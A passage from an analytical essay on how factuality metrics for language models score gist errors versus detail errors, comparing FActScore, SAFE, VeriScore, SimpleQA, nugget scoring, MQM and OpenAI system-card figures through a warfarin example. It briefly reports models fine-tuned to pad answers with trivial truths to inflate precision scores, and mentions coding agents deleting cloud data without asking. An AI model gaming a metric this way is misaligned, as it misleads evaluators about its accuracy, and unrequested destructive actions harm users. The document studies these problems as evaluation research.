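The larger models hardly made the mistake. The smaller Qwen model made it often, but it did just as badly on unrelated words, so the theme does not explain its errors. Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, ran a similar test on GPT-4.1 with 120 words from eight lists. The model recognised every studied word and wrongly accepted 11.4% of the theme words, compared with 5.3% of other new words. Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B rejected every theme word. Cao and colleagues count the GPT-4.1 result as a human-like false memory, but the effect is much smaller than in humans.

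These tests also differ from the human ones because the list stays in the model's context, so the model can consult it, as a person could with the list on the table. *The Price of Meaning* (Barman, Starenky and colleagues, 2026) compared systems that can and cannot check the list. A database that searches by similarity of meaning accepted 58.3% of theme words, the same rate as in *The Geometry of Forgetting*. A graph-based memory accepted 20.8%, and a language model with the list in its context accepted none.

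Barman and colleagues prove that tuning alone cannot always stop a similarity search from wrongly accepting a related word. The search accepts any word whose score passes a threshold. If "sleep" lies at a weighted average of "bed", "rest" and "tired" in the space of meanings, its score is the same weighted average of their scores, so any threshold that accepts all three also accepts "sleep". Keyword search avoided this error completely, but its results matched those of a search by meaning on only 15.5% of queries.

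Cao and colleagues found a much larger effect with recombined facts. GPT-4.1 read a list of invented objects and their locations and then judged pairings, half of them false. When each object and location appeared in one pair, it accepted 16.9% of the false pairings. When each appeared in 20 pairs, it accepted 52.5%, although it still recognised at least 97% of the true ones. The model seems to have recognised the parts without reliably tracking which belonged together. Attributing a real discovery to the wrong scientist is the same sort of mistake, and whether it is a gist error or a detail error depends on the question.

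The best evidence for two separate channels comes from hybrid models, which combine attention (a mechanism for looking back at earlier text) with a compressed running state. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* tested two such models by having them read a text and then deleting either attention's record of it or the running state. With attention alone, the models kept 64–98% of their accuracy at looking up items, and with the running state alone they kept none. But they kept 70–80% of their accuracy at following an instruction to answer in a certain language with the running state alone, and about 1% with attention alone.

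The running state also led the models to accept words that only resembled what they had read. After reading "sunflower" and "moonlight", they accepted "sunlight", but they rejected it when using attention alone. Deleting a record puts a model in an unnatural condition, so the researchers also combined the attention record of one text with the running state of another. In at least 99% of cases, the facts in the answer came from the first text and the language came from the second.

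The dissociation runs in both directions, as fuzzy-trace theory requires. But the running state carries language, style and a general sense of topic, none of which is the main point of an answer. The result also concerns text in the prompt, whereas a model that gets a birthday wrong without a source document is relying on what it learned in training.

Comparing prompts is an easier method. *Beyond Math* (2024) asked models to identify fictional characters from dialogue, either by retrieving the answer directly from memory or by analysing relationships, events and personality. A difference in results between the two conditions could come from the strategy in the instructions, so it would not show that a model has two memory stores.

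Experiments on training suggest that gist and detail share a store. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small models on invented biographies. The models first learned how common each birthplace or employer was, stopped improving for a time, and then learned which belonged to whom. As soon as they had learned facts about individuals, they also began to make confident predictions about people they had never seen. The first stage differs from learning gist, because knowing which birthplaces are common does not give the main point of an answer about one person. Learning in stages also does not require two stores. *From Gist to Verbatim* (2026) reports that in an image model, gist-like and verbatim recall can emerge at different stages of a single memorisation process.

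Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, looked for a verbatim store more directly by inserting passages into the continued training of Pythia language models. The models needed a fair amount of repetition before they could reproduce a passage word for word, and later, presumably better, versions were more likely to do so. Reproducing a passage also drew on the models' general ability with language. Methods meant to make the models forget the passages often failed to remove them and damaged the models' other abilities, which would be surprising if the models had a separate verbatim store.

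## How claim-counting metrics treat the two kinds of error

Evaluators usually score a long answer by splitting it into atomic claims, checking each one against evidence and reporting the share that pass. A gist error and a detail error lower this score by the same amount, which is small when the answer contains many claims. Tests that use short questions also fail to separate the two kinds of error, because they accept an answer at only one level of specificity.

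### How the counting works

Min and colleagues set the pattern in 2023 with FActScore, which they designed for biographies. A language model splits the biography into claims. A program then looks up passages in a trusted source, in their case Wikipedia, and a model judges whether the passages support each claim. If *C(y)* is the set of claims in an answer *y*, and *S(y)* is the number of them that the source supports, the answer's score is its factual precision:

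*P(y)* = *S(y)* / |*C(y)*|

A model's FActScore is the average of *P(y)* over the prompts it answers, so refusals don't lower the score. Omissions don't lower it either. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that has high precision but omits how she returned to the line of succession and became queen.

ChatGPT's biographies scored 58.3% when human annotators checked them. Precision was lower for claims later in a biography, after basics such as nationality and profession. Many of the errors were therefore probably errors of detail, but the scores don't show how many.

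SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, followed in 2024. It checks claims with web searches and adds a measure of recall, so that a model can't get a high score by writing very little. The evaluator chooses a number *K* of supported claims that counts as full coverage. Recall and the combined score, called F1 at K, are then:

*R(y)* = min(*S(y)* / *K*, 1)

F1 at K = 2 × *P(y)* × *R(y)* / (*P(y)* + *R(y)*)

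The combined score is zero if the evidence supports none of the claims, and it is high only if precision and recall are both high. This recall differs from factual recall as defined earlier because it depends on how many supported claims an answer has, not which ones, so an answer can reach *K* supported claims without containing the fact the user asked for.

VeriScore (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) keeps SAFE's formula but changes what counts as a claim. FActScore and SAFE try to check everything in an answer. When Song and colleagues applied SAFE's extraction method to a range of texts, it produced "claims" such as "3.2 is a number" and "I am 1000% better". VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, each describing a single event or state with any details of time and place a checker needs to identify it. Human raters preferred its lists of claims to SAFE's in 93% of comparisons.

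Song and colleagues set *K* to the median number of claims that the tested models produced for each type of task. The median was 26 for biographies and 21 for questions from a forum where people ask for simple explanations. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) objects that models' behaviour can't determine how many facts a good answer needs, since that also depends on the question and on how much detail the user wants.

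An answer can also score low without containing many falsehoods. When annotators for Song and colleagues checked 320 claims against search results, the results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted only 2.8%, and were inconclusive for the rest. VeriScore puts contradicted and inconclusive claims into one "unsupported" category, so an obscure truth that a search fails to confirm lowers the score as much as a dangerous falsehood.

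The original metrics date from 2023 and 2024, but evaluators still use the method. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), a paper on training models to write more accurate long answers, uses VeriScore as its main metric, with GPT-5 as the underlying model. *ElementCheck* (2026) uses SAFE, VeriScore and two faster systems, VeriFastScore and FaStFact, as baselines. VeriFastScore uses a single trained model to extract and check all the claims in roughly one pass. FaStFact extracts claims from larger chunks of text and skips some searches when the model is already confident of a verdict. These changes make evaluation faster but no more sensitive to the main point. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) notes that most work on long answers still measures precision this way, and criticises both precision and recall metrics for treating an answer as a flat list of independent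 yes-or-no checks. A few newer metrics weight claims by importance.

### Scoring the warfarin answers

The table compares versions A, B and C of the warfarin answer with the correct answer, an answer that omits claim 1 (the ibuprofen warning) and an answer that contains only that warning. The comparison holds if the evaluator extracts the claims as listed, judges each correctly and sets *K* to 10.

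| Answer | Supported claims | Precision | F1 at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10 of 10 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Version A (ibuprofen is safe) | 9 of 10 | 90% | 0.90 |
| Version B (wrong year of approval) | 9 of 10 | 90% | 0.90 |
| Version C (tenfold dose) | 9 of 10 | 90% | 0.90 |
| Warning left out | 9 of 9 | 100% | 0.95 |
| Warning only | 1 of 1 | 100% | 0.18 |

Neither metric separates the three versions. Both also rank the answer without the warning above version B, although of the two, only version B tells the reader what to do. The warning by itself would be a good reply to someone with a sore back, but its F1 at 10 is a fifth of version A's, which tells the same person that ibuprofen is safe.

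VeriScore could even rank version A first, because its extractor skips advice and claim 1 is advice. If the extractor also treated "A person on warfarin can safely take ibuprofen" as advice, version A would have nine claims, all of them true, and a precision of 100%. Versions B and C would each have eight true claims out of nine, or 89%.

One false claim among *n* lowers precision by 100/*n* percentage points, so the penalty for a gist error shrinks as answers get longer. The penalty is 10 points in the warfarin example and would be 1.6 points in GPT-4's biographies, which averaged about 61 claims when Min and colleagues tested them. F1 at K can reward length further. With *K* at 21, the correct warfarin answer scores 0.65 because it has only ten claims. If version A made twelve more true statements about the drug, it would have 21 supported claims out of 22 and score 0.98.

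One advantage of equal weights is that evaluators don't have to agree on what matters in an answer. Equal weights may also do little harm for ranking models by overall accuracy, if models that make more detail errors also make more gist errors. But evaluators can't check this from the scores, which don't distinguish the two kinds of error.

### What happens when the key fact is false or missing

Wanner and colleagues used VITALERRORS, a set of 6,733 queries from six existing datasets, to test the effect of weighting claims equally. Of these queries, 3,000 come from three datasets of questions with a single answer, such as trivia questions. The other queries are open-ended, such as requests for a biography. GPT-4o wrote a paragraph in reply to each query and then produced two altered versions. It removed the most important information for answering the query from one and made that information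 false in the other. It was told to leave the rest of the paragraph unchanged.

The falsified answer about Geronimo replaces only the first mention of the Apache with Sioux. A later reference to "the Chiricahua Apache" remains, so the answer contradicts itself. The version with the key fact missing omits the first sentence and describes Geronimo's resistance to US and Mexican forces without naming his tribe.

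To measure such errors, Wanner and colleagues use the importance labels that GPT-4o gave each claim. They also had it draw up a list of facts that a good answer should contain, working from source documents, and label some of those vital. Their VITAL metrics use only the vital items:

- vital precision = supported vital claims / all vital claims in the answer;
- vital recall = vital facts that the answer contains / all vital facts on the list;
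- two response-level checks, one of which flags an answer if any vital claim is unsupported, and the other if any vital fact is missing.

The results for single-answer questions, in percent, were as follows.

| Measure | Unaltered | Key fact missing | Key fact false |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 82.58 | 82.75 | 76.63 |
| Vital precision | 72.81 | 72.22 | 48.73 |
| Vital recall | 52.44 | 27.45 | 36.70 |
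| Flagged for an unsupported vital claim | 45.03 | 42.17 | 89.53 |
| Flagged for a missing vital fact | 54.30 | 68.10 | 68.47 |

Falsifying the key fact lowered FActScore by six points and vital precision by 24. Removing the key fact did not lower FActScore at all. The average counts suggest that each falsification made a little over one extra claim unsupported. Vital precision fell more than FActScore mostly because it averages over four or five claims per answer, while FActScore averages over about 22.

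Length hides the error because accurate background raises the score. When Wanner and colleagues computed FActScore on only the first few claims of the falsified answers, it was around 60%, because the key fact usually comes near the start. The score rose as they included later claims. A reader who stops after the first sentence would get the least accurate part of an answer whose total score looks respectable.

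Vital precision can't detect an omission, since removing the key fact may leave no vital claims to check. In one example, the question is who wrote "I Wanna Dance with Somebody". GPT-4o labelled two of the 22 claims in the unaltered answer as vital, and both named a songwriter. The version without the key fact had 13 claims about the song and its success, none of them vital. Vital recall does respond to omissions, and it fell by 25 points.

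The response-level check for unsupported claims caught nearly 90% of the falsified answers, but it also flagged 45% of the unaltered ones. Some of those flags were probably correct, since GPT-4o makes mistakes of its own. Others may have come from gaps in the source documents or from claims wrongly labeled "vital". A flag is therefore weak evidence that the key fact was falsified. If one in ten answers were falsified and the check flagged both kinds at these same rates, only about 18% of the flagged answers would be falsified.

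The experiment also depends heavily on GPT-4o, which wrote the answers, altered them, split them into claims, judged whether the claims were true and classified which were vital. Wanner and colleagues acknowledge that its judgments of importance could be biased. A planted error is easier to define than a natural one, because whoever plants it has already decided what the main point is.

That decision makes less sense for open-ended requests, where the VITAL metrics have a much smaller advantage. A false key fact lowered FActScore by about five points (from 83.62 to 78.84) and vital precision by about seven (from 82.69 to 75.40). The response-level check flagged 74% of falsified answers but also 53% of unaltered ones. These answers contain more vital claims, so each answer has more chances to fail the check and each claim counts for less in vital precision.

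### Padding with trivial truths

A model can raise its precision without correcting any errors by adding claims that are certain to be true. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues point out in *CORE* (2024) that a biography of Joe Biden that repeats "Biden is a human" ten times could get a perfect score. If version A of the warfarin answer added ten claims like "Warfarin is a drug", its precision would rise from 90% to 95%.

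Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned two models to write biographies full of trivial statements. Mistral-7B's FActScore rose from 54.0% to 83.0%, and GPT-2, a much weaker model, reached 82.2%. In another test, they falsified about half of the supported claims in ordinary biographies and then appended trivial or repetitive sentences. With enough padding, the corrupted biographies scored higher than the clean ones. Training a model to maximise precision could therefore teach it to pad its answers with trivial or repetitive claims.

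Core is a filter that they place between the splitting step and the checking step. It keeps only claims that are informative and don't repeat one another. To measure how informative a claim *c* is, it starts from a set *H* of statements that would be true of almost anyone in the domain, such as "this person exists" or "this person is famous", and gives the claim the weight:

*w(c)* = −log *P(c | H)*

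A claim that is 99% likely given those statements has a weight of about 0.01, and one that is 1% likely has a weight of about 4.6. Core then selects the set of claims with the greatest total weight in which no claim implies another and all claims follow from the original text. The evaluator checks only the selected claims and computes precision as before.

Core lowered the scores of Mistral-7B's padded biographies from 83.0% to 36.2%, but those of its normal biographies only from 54.0% to 49.6%. Scores for GPT-2's padded biographies dropped to 0.68%. The filter also worked with SAFE on medical questions, where scores for Mistral-7B's padded answers fell from 83.6% to 4.23% and those for its normal answers from 83.4% to 71.3%. Jiang and colleagues caution that the filter depends on the models that judge implication and probability, and that other tricks may still get past it.

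Core solves the padding problem but still doesn't distinguish gist errors from detail errors. It weights claims by how surprising they are, and a surprising claim may have little to do with the question. The year US regulators approved warfarin, for example, is hard to guess, so Core would presumably keep it. Jiang and colleagues also describe a version that drops claims a model judges irrelevant, but because that judgment is yes-or-no, the remaining claims still count equally. If all ten warfarin claims passed the filter, versions A, B and C would again tie at nine out of ten.

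The filter can also increase the penalty for a detail error. *CORE* gives the example of a sentence saying that Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11 in 1969. An evaluator could split it into four increasingly specific claims: that he was a pilot, that he was the Command Module Pilot, that he held this role on Apollo 11, and that he did so in 1969. If a model wrote 1968 instead, three of the four claims would be true, for a precision of 75%. But the last claim implies the others, so Core would keep only that one, and the score would be zero.

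Removing overlapping claims makes sense, because otherwise a model could earn four points for one fact. But here Core also discards the coarser true claims that make this a detail error under the implication test. The sentence scores 75% or zero depending on how the evaluator handles overlapping claims, and neither score reflects whether the year mattered.

### Short answers and a single level of specificity

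Short-answer tests avoid the weighting problem because each answer needs only one piece of information. The best known is SimpleQA, which Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) describe in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. It has 4,326 questions, written to be hard for GPT-4. Each question has a single reference answer and is worded to show how specific that answer should be. For example, a question must ask "what year" or "what date" instead of "when", and "which city" instead of "where".

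A model grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A correct response contains the full reference answer and doesn't contradict it. An incorrect response contradicts it, and any other response counts as not attempted. One question asks for the day, month and year the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim was born. The reference answer is 24 June 1896. "25 June 1896" and "24 June 1796" both count as incorrect. "June 1896" is true but incomplete, so it counts as not attempted, as does "I don't know".

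Every incorrect answer on such a test is a gist error by the definition used here, because the question asks for the particular that the model got wrong. The test therefore can't measure how often models make detail errors, although nearly a third of its reference answers are dates and about a quarter are names of people. It also doesn't measure how far a wrong answer is from the right one. For example, "25 June 1896" and "24 June 1796" are both wrong, but only the first would help someone who wanted to know which century Racim worked in.

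The main score gives no credit for a less specific truth either. If a model gets *c* questions right and *i* wrong and doesn't attempt *n*, its score is:

F = 2*c* / (2*c* + 2*i* + *n*)

Suppose two models each answer 40 out of 100 questions correctly. On the other 60, one gives true but vague answers and the other declines to answer. Both score 0.57. A third model that answers the same number correctly but gets the other 60 wrong scores 0.40. The formula therefore treats a vague answer as better than a wrong one, but no better than declining to answer. In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) changed the grader's instructions to accept true answers that are less specific than the reference. The GRANOLA QA question set instead lists correct answers at several levels of detail.

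*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) is now the most prominent version in use, with 1,000 questions selected from the original and corrected. It also grades numbers less strictly. The original grader required a number to match the reference to its last significant figure, so it marked a model wrong for saying that 8,333 UN Volunteers served in 2019 when the reference said 8,282. The new reference allows any number from 8,199 to 8,365. Small counts must still be exact, while most larger quantities have a margin of about 1% or 5%. The margin depends on the size and type of the number, so it can't reflect what a particular user needs the number for.

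The new grader is also instructed to judge only the part of a response that directly answers the question. In one case, a model correctly named the governor of Assam for a period in 1949 but gave an end date for his term a year later than the one in the question. Only the name counts towards the grade, whereas under claim counting the wrong date would lower the score as much as a wrong name. If the ibuprofen question were on the test, version A would fail and versions B and C would pass. This would separate gist errors from detail errors, but the tenfold dose error would go unpenalized.

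Scores have risen quickly. In 2024, the best model that Wei and colleagues tested, OpenAI's o1-preview, had an F-score of 44.8 on the original test. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro led SimpleQA Verified with 55.6, ahead of GPT-5 with 52.3. By December, Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro answered 72.1% of the questions correctly. These models were working from memory. Haas and colleagues found that performance was nearly perfect when models could use tools such as web search, so the scores are a poor guide to the accuracy of a chatbot that looks things up.

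They also depend on how willing a model is to guess. In Epoch AI's own runs of the test, reported in *SimpleQA Verified*, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined only 2%. Since 27 August 2026, Epoch AI has therefore told models that there is no penalty for being wrong and asked for a single best guess. Among the models it retested, the average rate of declining fell from 15% to under 1%. Because Epoch AI reports the share of correct answers, this change makes the test a cleaner measure of what models know. But the test no longer measures whether a model that is unsure of a date would give the year or say nothing without that instruction.

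## Scoring schemes that grade errors by importance or severity

Evaluators gave some errors more weight than others well before language models wrote long answers. Some schemes weight a claim by how much it matters to the question, while others weight an error by how badly it could mislead a reader. The two approaches give different results for version C of the warfarin answer, where the tenfold dose matters little to the question about ibuprofen but could kill someone.

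### Vital and okay nuggets

In 2003 the question-answering track of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, included questions such as "What is a golden parachute?" Human assessors listed the pieces of information, or nuggets, that a good answer might contain and marked each one "vital" or "okay". One vital nugget was that a golden parachute is an agreement between a company and its top executives, while an okay nugget was that such agreements encourage executives not to resist a takeover.

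An assessor then looked for these nuggets in a system's answer. Let *V* be the number of vital nuggets on the list, *v* the number of them in the answer, and *o* the number of okay nuggets in the answer. TREC did not check the accuracy of everything else the system wrote. Instead, each nugget earned the answer an allowance of 100 characters, not counting spaces, and precision fell if the answer's length *L* exceeded the total allowance:

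- recall: *R* = *v* / *V*;
- precision: *P* = 1 if *L* is within 100(*v* + *o*), and otherwise 100(*v* + *o*) / *L*;
- score: F = 26*PR* / (25*P* + *R*), which treats recall as five times as important as precision.

An okay nugget therefore earns no credit of its own, but it justifies the space it takes up.

Suppose the warning about ibuprofen is the only vital nugget in the warfarin answer and the other nine claims are okay nuggets. Version A, which calls ibuprofen safe, contains no vital nugget and scores 0. Versions B and C each contain the vital nugget and eight okay ones, and both are well within their 900-character allowance, so both score 1. The scheme separates the gist error from the wrong year as sharply as possible. But it penalizes a false statement only for its length, so the tenfold dose goes unpunished, and calling ibuprofen safe scores no worse than not mentioning it.

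When a list has only one or two vital nuggets, a single assessor's decision can also move a score from zero to nearly one. Lin and Demner-Fushman (2006), in *Will Pyramids Built of Nuggets Topple Over?*, proposed asking several assessors and weighting each nugget by how many of them call it vital, so that a nugget they disagree on gets an intermediate weight. The VITAL metrics of Wanner and colleagues use the same two labels, but a language model assigns them.

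### Weights assigned by language models

Jafari and colleagues weight the facts that an answer should contain. They retrieve documents about the question, extract facts from them and merge near-duplicates. A language model then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance (how directly it helps answer the question) and for salience (how central it is to the topic). If a fact *f* has a relevance rating of *r* and a salience rating of *s*, its importance is:

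imp(*f*) = *α*(*r* − 1)/4 + *β*(*s* − 1)/4

Weighted recall is the total importance of the facts that the answer covers, divided by the total importance of all the reference facts. The constants *α* and *β* set how much each of the two ratings counts. If both constants are 1, a fact with two ratings of 5 has an importance of 2. A fact with two ratings of 1 has an importance of zero, so leaving it out does not lower weighted recall.

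The two ratings overlap more than these definitions suggest, because the rating model's instructions describe salience as importance for answering the query. Jafari and colleagues do not report comparing the ratings with human judgments.

They tested six models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, on 183 biographies and two sets of 200 other prompts. The models covered a few highly important facts fairly well but covered the full set less reliably. When the reference set contained only the top-ranked fact, recall was often lower if facts were ranked by relevance alone. Ranking by salience alone gave about the same recall as combining the two ratings, and sometimes slightly higher. The models therefore seemed better at including the most prominent fact about a topic than the one that best answered the question.

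The absolute scores are very low. For biographies, unweighted recall ranged from 3.0% to 10.9% and precision from 6.3% to 14.1%. Most failed claims were unsupported by the retrieved documents rather than contradicted by them, so gaps in the evidence may account for much of the shortfall. Jafari and colleagues conclude that models do better on precision than on recall. That holds for the biographies, but on LongFact, a set of questions covering 38 topics, three of the six models had higher recall than precision.

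This scheme weights only recall. Version A loses as much recall for omitting the warning as it would if it had said nothing about ibuprofen. Its false reassurance lowers precision no more than a wrong year would.

Ning, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *MAD-Fact*, weight both precision and recall. They illustrate the need for this with two answers to a question about China's largest ethnic minority and its culture. One correctly names the Zhuang but puts their population at over 18 million, when the correct answer is over 19 million. The other names the Han, who are the majority. Each answer has one error among its four claims, but the second is much worse. (Strictly, a population of over 19 million is also over 18 million, so a literal-minded checker would find no error in the first answer.)

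The weights come from an adaptation of the pyramid method, which researchers developed to evaluate summaries. In the original method, a point counts for more if more human-written summaries contain it. Ning and colleagues replace the human writers with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3 Opus. Each model answers the question, and a program splits the answers into claims and merges those with the same meaning. A claim that appears in all three answers has a weight of 4, one in two answers has a weight of 3, and one in a single answer has a weight of 2. The scores are:

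- weighted precision = total weight of the true claims in the answer / total weight of all its claims;
- weighted recall = total weight of the true claims in the answer / (*γ* × total weight of the merged reference claims), up to a maximum of 1.

The constant *γ* allows for redundant material in the reference set. If *γ* is 0.8, an answer gets full recall for covering 80% of the set's total weight.

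False claims are hard to weight with this method because they will seldom appear in the reference answers. Ning and colleagues do not explain how such a claim gets its weight, which affects the score. Suppose the ibuprofen warning has a weight of 4, the approval year and the dose each have a weight of 2, and the other seven claims each have a weight of 3. If a false claim takes the weight of the true claim it replaces, version A has a weighted precision of 25/29 (86%), compared with 27/29 (93%) for versions B and C. If every false claim gets the lowest weight instead, version A's precision rises to 25/27 (also 93%), so the weighting has almost no effect.

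To validate the scheme, two people with undergraduate degrees rated models' answers to 50 LongFact questions. Their ratings correlated with the combined weighted score at 0.701 (*p* = 0.036). That *p*-value is consistent with a comparison of nine data points, one for each model in the study. With so few points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.93. Ning and colleagues give no correlation for the unweighted score, so it isn't clear that the weights improved the match with human judgment.

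### Major and minor errors in translation

Annotators using Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework for evaluating translations, mark each faulty passage, choose an error category such as mistranslation or punctuation, and rate the error's severity. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, had professional translators apply a version of MQM to machine translations from English to German and from Chinese to English.

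In that version, an error is major if it may confuse or mislead the reader because it significantly changes the meaning or appears in a prominent part of the text. A minor error is noticeable but does not mislead. Each major error adds 5 points to the penalty and each minor error adds 1, except that minor punctuation errors add only 0.1. A passage so garbled that the annotator cannot pick out individual errors adds 25.

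To set these weights, Freitag and colleagues kept the weight of a minor error at 1, tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors, and chose the combination that gave the most stable ranking of translation systems when they resampled the test segments. The weights were therefore chosen to make rankings reproducible, not to measure how much harm the errors do. The choice of annotators also mattered, as crowd workers' ratings of the same systems produced a substantially different ranking from the one based on the professionals' annotations.

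Even trained annotators often disagree. Lommel, Popović and Burchardt (2014) found relatively low agreement in *Assessing Inter-Annotator Agreement for Translation Error Annotation*, partly because people differ over what a problem is, what caused it and how to fix it. Averages over many segments can still be useful because some disagreements cancel out, but one annotator's rating of a single error as major is weak evidence of its severity.

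MQM needs some adjusting before it can grade answers to questions. A translator should preserve every fact in the source, so an annotator might reasonably call a wrong year a major error. An evaluator of answers could instead define a major error as one that might lead a reader to do something harmful. Under that definition, versions A and C each have a major error, and version B has a minor one.

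The table compares the schemes. For weighted recall, it uses assumed relevance and salience ratings of 5 and 5 for the warning, 2 and 1 for the approval year, 2 and 2 for the dose, and 3 and 3 for every other claim. For weighted precision, a false claim is assumed to have the same weight as the claim it replaces.

| Scheme | Version A (ibuprofen is safe) | Version B (wrong year) | Version C (tenfold dose) |
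|---|---|---|---|
| Precision with equal weights | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| TREC nugget score | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Weighted recall, Jafari and colleagues | 79% | 97% | 95% |
| Weighted precision, Ning and colleagues | 86% | 93% | 93% |
| MQM-style penalty (lower is better) | 5 | 1 | 5 |

All four graded schemes penalize version A more than version B. But the wrong dose counts as a serious error only under the severity grade, because the importance weights depend on the question, which was about ibuprofen. To catch both problems, an evaluator has to grade severity as well as importance, as some medical benchmarks do by having physicians set the weights.

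### What OpenAI has reported

Developers publish system cards to describe how they tested a model. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the factuality results distinguish major errors from minor ones. A grading model with web access looked for both in answers to prompts typical of ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI charted these results, with browsing enabled:

| Model | Claims with an error, major or minor | Responses with at least one major error | Correct claims per response |
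|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The share of responses with a major error fell more than the share of claims with an error. From o3 to gpt-5-thinking, the first fell by 78% and the second by 65%. From GPT-4o to gpt-5-main, they fell by 44% and 26%.

Shorter answers explain part of this difference. If the error rates pool the claims from all responses, o3 made about 8.8 claims per response, of which 1.1 were wrong, and gpt-5-thinking made about 7.5, of which 0.34 were wrong. That is a 70% drop in wrong claims per response. The same calculation gives a 38% drop from GPT-4o to gpt-5-main. The remaining difference suggests that the newer models' errors were less often major, though it could also arise if their errors were more concentrated in a few bad responses.

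OpenAI checked the grader by having people assess the claims it had extracted. They agreed with the grader on 75% of claims, and OpenAI's review of the disagreements found that the grader tended to identify more of the real errors than the people did. But people were compared with the grader only on whether claims were correct, so the result doesn't show whether they would have agreed on which errors were major. The card doesn't define "major" or "minor". It includes full grading prompts for a separate test on LongFact and biography questions, but those prompts offer only the labels "true", "false" and "unsure".

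OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025), which covers GPT-5.2, uses both measures again. The reasoning version did about as well as its predecessors or slightly better. With browsing enabled, its hallucination rate was below 1% in each of five subject areas, including law and tax. The update does not define a major error either.

Later results mostly concern conversations in which users had reported a factual error. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.4 doubles down on safety as competition heats up* quotes OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.2 on such prompts. GPT-5.4's individual claims were 33% less likely to be false, and its whole responses were 18% less likely to contain any error. Some gap between the two figures is expected, because a response that goes from three errors to one still counts as containing an error. The hallucination section of OpenAI's GPT-5.5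 system card also has a single subsection, on cases flagged by users.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) measures whether the new model's response contains any error and whether it repeats the specific error the user reported. GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated the reported ones significantly less often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the same measures. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat the reported ones.

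Whether a user-reported error recurs is a rough measure of importance, since somebody cared enough to report it. But users can report only the errors they notice. A person who believed that 50 mg was a normal starting dose of warfarin would have no reason to report that dose, whereas a historian might well report a wrong date. The measure therefore favours errors that are easy to spot, which may be neither gist errors nor dangerous.

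OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update to the July card, tested the models on three sets of prompts: conversations heavy in facts, conversations with errors that users had reported, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. For each set, it measured the share of claims with an error and the share of responses with at least one. The updated GPT-5.6 Sol reduced error rates by roughly 60% on all three sets compared with GPT-5.5 Instant. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna reduced them by over 60% on the medical, legal and financial questions and by roughly 30% on the other two sets.

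Separating high-stakes questions is useful, but it doesn't distinguish between serious and minor errors in the answers. All three versions of the warfarin answer would belong to the high-stakes set, so the wrong approval year would count as much as the wrong advice.

These changes also make it hard to follow progress over time. The 4.8% figure for gpt-5-thinking covers major errors in typical conversations, while the GPT-5.6 and Astra results cover any error in conversations chosen because earlier models had failed in them. OpenAI warns that error rates on such prompts are much higher than in ordinary use.

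OpenAI does grade severity elsewhere, rating misaligned actions by coding agents from 0 to 4 for the GPT-5.6 card. Level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. This definition leaves room for judgment, but outsiders can apply it to an example and dispute the result. A similar definition of a major factual error would make the GPT-5 figures much more informative.

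### Objections to grading errors

Judgments of importance are partly subjective, and raters such as Mishra and colleagues' agree less on an error's type than on whether there is an error. It is fair to conclude that a graded score will be less reliable than a simple count of errors.

But a simple count also depends on judgments about detail. In the fact-checking system that Ning and colleagues built, three language-model agents debate whether each claim is true. They play a member of the public who attends to the main meaning, a critic who looks for small differences, and a news writer. One claim was that the Arctic Ocean covers about 14.05 million square kilometres, while the reference material gave 14.06 to 14.09 million. The public agent and the news writer accepted the claim because it said "about". The critic rejected it in both rounds but was outvoted, so the claim was labelled "true".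 The agents agreed on the figures but disagreed about how much precision the claim needed, and the label does not show that disagreement.

Equal weights also reflect a judgment that the approval year matters as much as the warning. Evaluators can judge importance more consistently by fixing the main point in advance. They can also pool several assessors' views, as Lin and Demner-Fushman proposed.

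The numerical weights are harder to defend. Suppose that in 100 answers, model X makes one major error and six minor ones, while model Y makes two major errors and no minor ones. With MQM's weights of 5 and 1, X has a penalty of 11 and Y has a penalty of 10, so Y ranks higher. If a major error counts for 10, the penalties are 16 and 20, and X ranks higher. Neither weight is obviously right. Researchers can use a stability test like the one Freitag and colleagues used to find weights that give reproducible rankings, but they still have to judge how many wrong dates are as bad as one piece of dangerous advice.

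Reporting separate rates for major and minor errors avoids having to decide how many minor errors count as much as one major error. Someone choosing a model for medical questions could prefer X, and someone compiling a chronology could prefer Y. A leaderboard or training method that needs a single score would still have to combine the two rates, but the people who run it could choose their own weights and state them openly. The GPT-5 system card shows that a developer can publish two numbers, although its numbers don't separate the two kinds of error cleanly. The first is the share of claims that contain any error, major or minor, and the second is the share of responses that contain a major error. Separate rates for major and minor errors, both per response, would be easier to interpret.

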